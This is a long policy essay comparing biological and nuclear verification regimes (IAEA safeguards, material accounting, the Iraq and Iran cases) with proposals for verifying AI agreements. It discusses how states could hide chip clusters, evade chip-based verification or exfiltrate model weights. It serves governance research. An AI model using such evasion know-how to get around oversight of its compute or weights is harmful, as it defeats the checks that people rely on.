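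In 1995 governments began to negotiate a protocol that would have added compliance checks to the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries would have had to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to a random selection of them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the checks would not catch a country determined to cheat, and that visitors could learn the secrets of its biodefense program and its drug companies. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the convention's review conference adjourned without a result.

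The American objection had a sound technical basis. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and a government can keep a tiny sample of a pathogen, grow a stockpile when it wants one and destroy the evidence before inspectors arrive. Inspectors who find no violation therefore learn little about what a plant will make next month.

Supporters of the protocol wanted to make cheating harder and riskier, even if it couldn't be detected with certainty. A government that cheated would have to falsify records and keep many employees quiet. UN inspectors in Iraq showed that this could work. They found that the country had imported tonnes more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to having had a biological weapons program. But Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept far more intrusive inspections than the protocol would have allowed.

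Governments took up verification again in December 2022, when they set up a working group on ways to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, including verification. They asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it missed that date. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to verify compliance with the convention using AI. The next review conference is due by 2027. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block the creation of a verification body.

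## How nuclear safeguards and security work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, has inspectors to check that countries comply, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the NPT, in force since 1970, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them and must open its nuclear material to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna. Calls for an "IAEA for AI" usually refer to these inspections, which look for governments that are making weapons. Other institutions deal with theft and accidents, and they have much weaker international powers.

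### Safeguards, security and safety

Suppose 8 kg of plutonium goes missing from a plant. If the government secretly moved it to a weapons laboratory, that is diversion, which safeguards exist to detect. If an employee stole it to sell, security failed. If it leaked through a cracked pipe, safety failed. The plant's accounts might look the same in all three cases.

| | Safeguards | Security | Safety |
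|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Detect governments diverting material to weapons | Prevent theft and sabotage | Prevent accidents |
| Main treaty | NPT | Amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
| Who inspects | IAEA | National authorities | National regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Compulsory international inspection | Yes, in most countries | No | No |

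Inspectors worry most about highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. Enrichment plants raise the percentage, usually with centrifuges. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants can separate it after the fuel is used. Enrichment and reprocessing plants therefore need much closer attention than ordinary power stations.

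### How much material matters, and how soon

The IAEA's unit for safeguards is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235). A bomb can be made with less. The one dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

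Inspectors also need to detect a diversion before the country can use the material in a weapon. The IAEA estimates how long a well-prepared country would take to turn each type of nuclear material into metal bomb parts, and bases its timeliness goals on these estimates.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal; 1 to 3 weeks from other forms | One month |
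| The same materials in used fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The goals come from a 2001 glossary, but the IAEA (2025) still applied the one-month goal to Iran in a letter last year. The goals leave little margin, because a country that already had plutonium metal, and had built and tested everything else it needed, could finish the metal parts before inspectors on monthly visits found the plutonium missing.

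### How inspectors check a country's declaration

A country first declares its nuclear material and the design of every facility that handles it. It should tell the IAEA about a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Before 1992, the deadline was 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived, when the plant might be almost finished.

The operator then records all the material that enters and leaves each part of the plant. Normally once a year, staff measure everything on hand and compare the total with the records. The government sends the results to the IAEA.

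Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether a container has been opened but doesn't prevent anyone from opening it. Inspectors must measure the contents again if a seal is broken. If the seals and recordings are intact, inspectors have "continuity of knowledge" and can trust their earlier measurements.

During an inspection, inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports, count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They also look for attempts by the government to deceive them, such as replacing real fuel with dummy fuel or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the visit.

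Inspectors can't measure everything, so they choose items at random. The IAEA sets a "high" detection probability at 90 percent and a "low" one at 20 percent. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and someone has emptied four of them. If measuring a can always reveals whether it is empty, inspectors must measure 44 cans for a 90 percent chance of finding an empty one, but only six for a 20 percent chance. The low setting takes much less work and may still deter a government that thinks a one-in-five chance of exposure is too high.

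### The Additional Protocol

These steps can show that a country's declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. A government could account for every gram in its declared plants and still run a secret plant elsewhere. To address this, the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, requires countries that adopt it to also give information about uranium mines, centrifuge factories and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places with no declared material, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors on such visits found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran.

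The protocol is voluntary. If a country has it in force, the IAEA can eventually draw a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA has drawn that conclusion for 75 countries and is still evaluating 63.

IAEA safeguards cover some countries less fully than others. In 2024 the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 15 of the 190 countries where it applied safeguards, because they still had the outdated original version of an agreement for countries with very little nuclear material. That version doesn't require them to admit inspectors. The five countries that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers let the IAEA inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, IAEA agreements cover only specified facilities and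 materials, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

### The material balance equation

At a power reactor, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, and any missing one is a problem. At a reprocessing plant, plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid, sticks to equipment and ends up in waste. The operator calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

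for a set period. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 380 kg. Then 20 kg is unaccounted for, or two and a half significant quantities.

The difference may be only measurement error. If the plant measures the 8,000 kg with an error of 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An inspector who raised an alarm whenever more than 8 kg was unaccounted for would do so in about 46 percent of years with nothing missing and 50 percent of years with 8 kg missing, so the alarm would be almost useless for detecting a loss of that size.

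To keep false alarms down to 5 percent, the inspector must set the threshold at 1.645 times the uncertainty, or about 132 kg. For a 95 percent chance of crossing that threshold, the true loss has to be twice as large:

3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is enough for more than 30 bombs. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar estimate of 246 kg for Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho (cited in Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

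Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes several discrepancies that took years to explain. One was at a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, which by 1994 had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, probably much of it powder stuck inside the equipment. The instrument for measuring this powder had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or 10 kg, so it couldn't rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open. The operator resisted until a campaign group publicized the dispute, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment. In November 1996 the operator announced that it had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg.

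Accounting did eventually uncover a leak at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant. A broken pipe spilled liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and the plant's safety instruments didn't alert staff. The safeguards department noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. The discovery was useful to the operator but came far too late to meet a one-month goal.

Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airports do. This would help them detect large losses, but at a plant with an uncertainty of 80 kg, it can't make the accounts sensitive enough to detect a loss of 8 kg. For that, inspectors need better measurements or other kinds of evidence.

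### What inspectors add at large plants

One remedy is to balance the material accounts more often, which inspectors call near-real-time accountancy. If the plant in the example did so every month, about 667 kg would pass through in each period, with an uncertainty of about 7 kg. With the threshold set the same way, removing 8 kg in a single month would trigger an alarm about one time in three, compared with one in 16 for yearly accounts. This calculation ignores errors in measuring the stock inside the plant. Monthly accounts also produce more false alarms, since a 5 percent rate each month gives a 46 percent chance of at least one in a year. A government that took less than 1 kg a month would still be hard to catch.

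Inspectors therefore also watch the routes by which plutonium could leave. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) describes the system at Rokkasho. The IAEA chose just under 100 tanks and other vessels that mattered for safeguards, and checked how the operator calibrated them. For the most important ones, inspectors attended three full calibrations. They traced critical pipes before workers sealed the rooms, and a laser scanner recorded the layout so that later scans could reveal changes. Experts who advised on the system also recommended cameras, continuous monitoring of the process and an on-site laboratory to avoid sending samples to Austria.

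An operator trying to remove plutonium secretly would have to defeat several of these measures at once, which is much harder than hiding 8 kg in the accounts. But inspectors need access from the design stage. At Rokkasho, the operator's contracts made design changes very difficult, and the IAEA didn't yet know exactly what it needed. At an older plant in Tokai, Johnson and Ehinger found that early attempts to add safeguards after construction were unusable or inadequate.

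### South Africa, Iraq and North Korea

The IAEA's best-known success is its verification of South Africa's disarmament. The country secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the program in March 1993. Inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, then compared this with the amount South Africa had declared. After an early discrepancy in the uranium balance, they took more measurements of the plant's waste. The IAEA eventually found the declaration consistent with the evidence. Inspectors also watched workers make the shafts at a nuclear test site unusable.

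South Africa wanted the world to believe its declaration, so it opened its records and let inspectors visit any site they asked to see. This is good evidence that inspectors can confirm an honest declaration, even about past production, but weaker evidence that they can catch a government that lies.

Iraq, which had joined the NPT in 1969, lied about its nuclear program. Inspectors checked its declared reactor fuel about twice a year and found nothing missing, even in November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War. After the war, inspectors with much broader powers discovered a large secret enrichment program, part of it in other buildings at the site where the fuel had been checked. Iraq had also begun a crash program to use its declared reactor fuel for a bomb, which it hoped to finish before the IAEA could react.

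The inspectors had counted correctly, but in practice they had checked only what Iraq declared. The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform program that led to the Additional Protocol.

North Korea was an early test of the tougher approach. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The IAEA's chemical analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times, so the declaration was false. North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and the IAEA reported the country to the UN Security Council in 1993. Inspectors can warn other governments but have no power to stop a country, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

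### Lost access in Iran

IAEA inspectors have not seen Iran's declared uranium for almost 18 months. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors. According to an IAEA statement (2025), they had returned to many undamaged facilities by November, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. After new American and Israeli attacks in February 2026, inspections stopped again. Since then, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr power plant.

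The main concern is uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the attacks began. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, so by mid-November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks. Satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but they can't show whether that uranium is still there.

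Iran declared a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors had already lost their best way to look for undeclared sites when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

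Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also fears that others will misuse confidential information about its program, and has complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for such information. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief repeated in late November that the IAEA must first condemn the attacks.

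The fear of attack is reasonable, since an inspection report could help an enemy choose targets. But the IAEA maintains that Iran can't suspend its agreement under any circumstances. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany that no technical obstacle prevents access. The IAEA can't conclude that the uranium is still in peaceful use, but it has no proof that Iran has diverted it. If Iran readmits inspectors, they will have to find and measure the uranium again, and some of it may lie under rubble.

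### Security against theft and sabotage

IAEA inspectors have no formal authority over theft by employees, criminals or terrorists. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987, at first mainly covered material in international transport. An amendment that took effect in May 2016 extended it to civilian material in domestic use and storage, and required countries to protect nuclear facilities from sabotage. Countries must also criminalize theft and sabotage and cooperate to recover stolen material. The convention doesn't cover military material, which includes most of the world's highly enriched uranium.

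Each government sets and enforces its own security rules. Under the amended convention, responsibility for security "rests entirely" with the country concerned. A government can invite the IAEA to send security advisers, but it can also decline, ignore their advice or keep their report secret. Governments defend this secrecy because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. As a result, other countries can't easily tell how well a neighbor protects its plutonium, even though enough stolen plutonium for one bomb could threaten all of them.

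National inspectors can be demanding. American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to test security at each nuclear power plant at least every three years, and the tests must include mock attacks. But even the most sensitive sites can have weak security. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of a building full of highly enriched uranium. Some cameras were broken, and guards had grown used to false alarms.

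Employees are harder to stop because they already have access. In 1992 an engineer at a research institute in Podolsk, Russia, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months. He knew how much loss the institute accepted as normal and took less than that. The police caught him by chance while looking for his neighbors, who had stolen some batteries. Lyman points out that better accounting would help against thieves as well as governments. But the IAEA has no authority over the other main protections, such as background checks.

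### Safety licenses and peer review

Safety is also a national responsibility. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, countries report on their reactors and review one another's reports, normally every three years. The convention doesn't require them to admit foreign inspectors.

In the United States, a company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build and operate a commercial reactor. The company must show in advance how the reactor would withstand equipment failures, earthquakes and other accidents. An operating license initially lasts up to 40 years, and the company must apply to extend it. The NRC can order a plant to shut down.

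The NRC has also long stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two per site. They can enter the control room without notice, watch repairs and read the plant's internal reports of problems. The NRC has traditionally moved inspectors to another site after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Plant owners pay most of the NRC's costs through fees, but they can't choose their inspectors.

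Since the Three Mile Island accident, the industry has also run its own reviews through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Plant owners have a stake in each other's safety because they share accident costs under the Price-Anderson Act and because one accident could turn the public against every reactor. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and grades the plant. Chief executives see how their competitors scored, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The public doesn't see the reports, which makes staff more willing to admit mistakes to the reviewers but means outsiders have to trust that the reviews are rigorous.

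Neither system prevented a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimeter thick held back the high-pressure water inside. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced that decision.

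## Which parts of the biological and nuclear comparisons hold for AI

Proposals to oversee AI the way governments oversee nuclear material depend on an argument from analogy with five premises:

1. The danger depends on a scarce input.
2. That input passes through few hands.
3. Inspectors can measure it.
4. Violations leave traces.
5. The parties agree on what counts as danger.

If all five hold, governments can license the input, keep count of it and act when the count is wrong. For AI, the input could be the chips used to train a model or the finished model's weights, and the two give very different results.

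| Premise | Fissile material | Pathogens | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Yes | Partly; many occur in nature, but the skill to use them is rarer | Yes for training the newest models, but less so each year | No, once copies spread |
| Few hands | Mostly; few countries enrich uranium or separate plutonium | No | Yes at the factory, less so after sale | Yes for secret weights, no for open ones |
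| Measurable | Yes, with some error | Poorly; a tiny hidden sample can grow | Inspectors can count chips but can't easily see what they compute | Inspectors can recognize a file but can't count its copies |
| Traces | Usually | Sometimes | Yes for large data centers, few for small ones | Few |
| Agreed danger | Largely | Partly | No | No |

### Countable chips with many uses

The chip industry is highly concentrated, while uranium has many sources, as Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of those chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory and, in the worst case, halt production.

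Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. In the earlier example, 50,000 chips were enough to train a model above the American compute threshold.

An inspector learns less from counting chips than from measuring uranium. Uranium's enrichment level shows how far the material is from use in a weapon, but chips have no comparable measure, because the same H100 can train a frontier model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Nearly all of this work is legal and profitable, so a large chip purchase isn't suspicious in the way a plutonium purchase would be.

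### Weights can be copied at almost no cost

An inventory check can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the owner has 8 kg less, but it would miss the copying of a model's weights, which leaves the original in place. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is an 800-gigabyte file. It fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send it in about 11 minutes.

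Developers can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, copying out the same file would take more than a week, which gives security staff time to notice. But a speed limit may not stop a determined government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a post explaining a rewrite of the company's safety framework, cites a RAND report that called protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible".

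About a dozen H100 chips have enough memory to run a 400-billion-parameter model, so chip controls limit who can train a frontier model much more than who can run a stolen or published one. Police who seize a hard drive containing a stolen model can't tell how many copies the thief has sent elsewhere, whereas they can weigh recovered uranium to check whether any is still missing.

### Software improvements make hiding easier

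A country needs about as much plutonium for a bomb today as it did in 1970, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Epoch AI's best guess is that it falls tenfold a year. *How to Catch a GPU* examines what smaller projects would mean for inspectors.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building, so it can usually be identified in satellite images. One automated classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container.

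At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s need about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed for the same capability fell tenfold, 1,000 chips could reach it in the same time, and satellite analysts probably wouldn't notice them. The paper concludes that finding hidden chips is the part of an AI agreement most likely to fail as the compute threshold falls. If a government actively hid its chips, even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 might escape detection. These estimates come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be better at detecting hidden chips.

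### No agreed test of safety

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the nuclear comparison fails on measurement. Inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, but a test of an AI model can only show that the model has an ability, not rule one out. An AI evaluator may also have to judge a model that is better than she is at the task, a problem nuclear inspectors don't face. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that research into models' inner workings can't yet provide evidence all AI experts would accept.

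Imperfect tests can still be useful. American regulators rely on the list of select agents even though it can't include undiscovered viruses. But an international agreement needs a line that both sides recognize. A government accused of building a dangerous AI model can say that the test was wrong, but it would have to explain undeclared plutonium.

### Training resembles nuclear work, and the finished model resembles a pathogen

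AI is most like nuclear technology while a developer is training a new frontier model. Training takes a large site, a lot of electricity, and chips from a handful of suppliers. Few companies can afford it.

A finished AI model is more like a pathogen than like nuclear material. Someone with one copy of a model or one sample of a pathogen can make more, and can work with it in a small room. In both cases, the same knowledge can help produce a treatment or a weapon. A dozen chips in a rented office would be at least as hard to find as the unlicensed laboratory in Reedley.

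The comparison with pathogens also holds only in part. A model needs chips to run on, unlike a virus, which can spread from one infected worker without anyone's help. But using a pathogen as a weapon takes laboratory skill, whereas a model can explain to its user what to do next.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) borrowed directly from biology. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modeled loosely on biosafety levels:

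- ASL-1 covered models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, including Anthropic's own models at the time.
- ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous abilities.
- Anthropic left ASL-4 and above for later.

Anthropic's higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) required stricter containment, such as better protection of the weights, and stricter controls on use. Containment is the closer parallel with biosafety. The controls on use have no real biosafety equivalent, because level 4 laboratories don't offer their pathogens to the public as AI developers offer their models. Anthropic itself noted that the highest biosafety level covers pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs were for models that nobody had built.

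The scheme had some success. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and says the policy led it to develop better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. But the company found the boundaries between levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Biologists have an easier task because they can study the same strain of tuberculosis for years.

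In February 2026 Anthropic stopped using the levels to set precautions for future models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised that April, explains that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. The policy now describes the kind of argument a developer should make about the risk from its models. This approach is more flexible, but outsiders have a harder time saying that the company has broken a rule.

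The commitment to pause became narrower too, and unlike biosafety levels, the new version depends partly on what competitors are doing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the April version, Anthropic commits to delay highly capable models mainly in two cases: when it has a clear lead and can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or when all its competitors have strong safety measures and it hasn't matched them. It can still choose to pause in other cases.

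### An IAEA for AI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA (Logos Press' *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the IAEA is a suitable model and that the agency's mix of methods makes cheating detectable in practice. It gives the discovery of Iran's secret enrichment plants as an example.

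The IAEA example is weaker than it looks because, as Baker found, the agency learned of secret facilities in Iran, North Korea and Syria mainly or entirely through tips from intelligence agencies. Its inspectors did valuable work investigating those tips, but an AI agency would probably depend on its members' intelligence agencies too.

Deciding whom to inspect would be harder. An AI agency that exempted the leading powers from inspection, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely does, would miss most frontier developers, which are in the United States and China. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent, because each side inspected the other. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design.

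Countries also need a reason to join an inspection system. The IAEA's statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires the agency to spread the benefits of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help isn't used for military purposes. Countries accept inspectors partly in return for civilian technology. An AI agency could offer chips or access to models, but many countries can already buy both.

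Like the IAEA, a new agency would also have no power to enforce its findings, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. A country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with 90 days' notice. If an AI treaty had the same notice period, a country could give notice and finish training a new frontier model, which took 70 days in the earlier example, before its obligations ended. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that AI develops much faster than diplomacy. After the Gulf War exposed the gap in nuclear inspections, the IAEA took six years to approve the Additional Protocol.

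### Verifying agreements through chips and data centers

Two governments could agree to verify each other's large training runs without creating an agency. In a study done mostly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, Baker examined nuclear nonproliferation treaties, American-Russian arms limits and test bans. The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failures, though some violations may have gone undiscovered. Earlier and weaker versions did have major failures.

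Baker concludes that verifying AI agreements could be about as difficult as nuclear verification if engineers and governments prepare for it. Engineers would have to find affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing trade secrets, and governments would have to start with a limited system that they could expand. The IAEA began this way, by inspecting only research reactors.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out the details for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centers did the work their owners declared, and that nobody was hiding others. The paper proposes six largely independent sources of evidence, each with its own weakness:

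- Security features in the chips could record what the chips do, but each side would have to trust the other's suppliers.
- Devices on the network could intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware.
- Power meters and other sensors could show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Inspectors would probably need separate, trusted computers to check the results.
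- Whistleblowers could report violations, unless the few people who knew about them were loyal.
- Interviews could reveal inconsistencies, unless the staff lied well.
- Intelligence agencies could investigate without permission, but other countries would struggle to check their claims.

According to the paper, a cheating government could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, so an agreement signed today would depend mostly on informants and spies, though nobody knows how well these methods would work.

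Researchers are developing some of the technical parts of verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to locate a chip from the time it takes to answer a trusted server. No signal can travel faster than about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of it. This method is much less invasive than a visit, but it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center and the outside world as evidence of how its owner used the chips. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's verification tools for possible use on AI.

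These methods would do little about researchers who discover how to train a dangerous model with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers agreements that would limit the research itself and lists 28 ways to verify them, including ways to find secret projects and monitor high-risk organizations. Such agreements would address the falling need for compute more directly, but monitoring what scientists study is much more intrusive than counting chips.

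### Industry peer review

AI developers could also copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American plant owners inspect one another. Staff from several developers would visit a competitor, read its incident reports, watch how it approves a release and tell its chief executive how the company compares with the others. They would often know better than an outside auditor where to look for problems.

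Competition is the main obstacle to peer review among AI developers. Many American power companies historically served separate regions, so they lost little by sharing a better way to maintain a pump. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an engineer reviewing a rival could bring back what they learn about how it trains its models. Reviewing only security and incident response could avoid some of this problem. Unlike reactor owners, AI developers also don't share the cost of one another's accidents.

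Anthropic's April policy includes a milder form of peer pressure. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a release.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They expect it to fail as the technology spreads, and they think the attempt would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a fragile defense. They would rather build society's resilience to misuse, whoever has the models. They also point out that a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same persuasive email could be used for advertising or fraud, so much of the defense has to come from measures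 outside the model, such as email filters.

Kierans and colleagues cite a related objection by Kapoor that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve centralized control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophes. They reply that they are comparing AI with civilian nuclear power, where the danger is an accident rather than a war. This answers only part of the objection, because power stations are also large physical objects, while AI models can be copied onto a hard drive.

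The critics are probably right that, in the long run, restrictions can only delay a model's spread once it can be copied and others can build its equal with less compute. But a delay can be very useful, because some defenses take years to build. The new federal rules on DNA screening, for example, won't take full effect until October 2027. Resilience also helps little against an attack that does most of its damage the first time. Restrictions therefore make most sense as a way to gain time for better defenses. A government that restricted AI models but never required private DNA suppliers to screen their orders would waste much of that time.

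### Whether nuclear rules held back a useful industry

Other critics fear that AI rules would repeat the mistakes of nuclear regulation. American utilities canceled more than 100 planned reactors, including all those ordered between 1974 and 1978. Critics partly blame the cancellations on slow licensing and on safety rules that changed during construction. Coal plants produced some of the electricity instead, and their pollution shortened many lives. If AI can speed up the search for new medicines, delaying it could also shorten lives.

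Regulation was only one cause of the cancellations. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made long construction projects more expensive. Kierans and colleagues offer aviation as a counterexample, arguing that strict documentation and outside checks helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability, but they give little evidence for this.

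Critics of nuclear costs mostly complain about safety licensing, not about IAEA inspectors counting fuel. Their objection is therefore a stronger argument against requiring approval before every release, as the MONITOR Act would, than against audits or reporting.

### Lessons for audits, thresholds and liability

The inspectors' failure in Iraq shows why AI auditors should not check only what a developer declares. They should be able to search computing records for undeclared training runs, and the law should protect employees who report such runs. Confidentiality is a manageable problem. The United States and Russia found ways to inspect each other's missiles, and Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms.

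The anthrax case at Dugway shows the risk of relying on certificates, because most controls ended once the laboratory had classed the anthrax as dead. Publishing a model's weights has a similar effect, since the developer can't control the copies afterward. Auditors should examine the decision to publish with particular care, and test how cheaply someone could remove the safeguards.

A compute threshold needs to be revised more often than a nuclear one. Officials should be able to tighten it, just as they can tighten the list of select agents, but the July FRONTIER Act would not allow this. Biosafety levels depend on the work as well as the microbe. AI rules could require more precautions when a developer removes a model's safeguards or connects the model to laboratory equipment, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

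Nuclear liability is a most useful precedent for developers that run their own AI models, because they are few and can keep records of use. Kierans and colleagues note that a nuclear operator stays liable for harm caused by third parties if it failed to take adequate security measures. A similar rule would make an AI developer pay for attacks that used its model weights if it had guarded them badly, giving it a reason to improve security before a theft. Biology is a less useful precedent for liability because the victims of an outbreak may never learn where it began. People harmed by a copied model could also struggle to trace its source, so precautions before its release or theft would protect them better than a right to sue afterward.
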